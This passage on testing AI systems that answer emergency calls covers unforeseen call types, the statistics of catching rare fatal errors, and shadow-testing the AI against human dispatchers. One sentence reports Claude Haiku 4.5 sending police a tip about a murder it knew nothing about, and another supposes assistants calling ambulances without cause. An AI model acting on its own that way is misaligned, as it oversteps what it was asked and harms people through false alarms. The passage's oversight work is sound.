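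Other problems will show up only through incidents. Dispatchers already know that some callers whisper because there is an intruder in the house, and that others describe the gasps of a cardiac arrest as snoring, so testers can check whether the AI understands such calls. Testers are less likely to think of a load that does not exist yet. For example, personal AI assistants might start calling ambulances for their owners when they can't tell whether anything is wrong, much as Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a tip about a murder it had no information about.

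Rare mistakes are also hard to find in advance. Suppose the AI misjudges a fatal emergency once in 100,000 calls. The city would need about 300,000 calls, or 14 months, for a 95% chance of seeing the mistake. If the supplier replaced the model every three months, the city would have slightly less than an even chance of seeing the mistake before the version changed. Human dispatchers make different mistakes from one another, but the same model may repeat its mistake in every city that uses it. This repetition also makes the mistake easier to find if cities share their records, because twenty cities of this size would together receive 300,000 calls in about three weeks.

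Somebody would still have to recognise the mistake. The dispatch record would show only that the AI answered promptly and classed the call as minor, so the city would have to compare the AI's decisions with hospital and death records. The city could start before the AI answers any calls, by letting the AI listen to calls that people are handling and recording what it would have done. A person would still help the patients, and the city could investigate every case in which the AI would have sent an ambulance too late.
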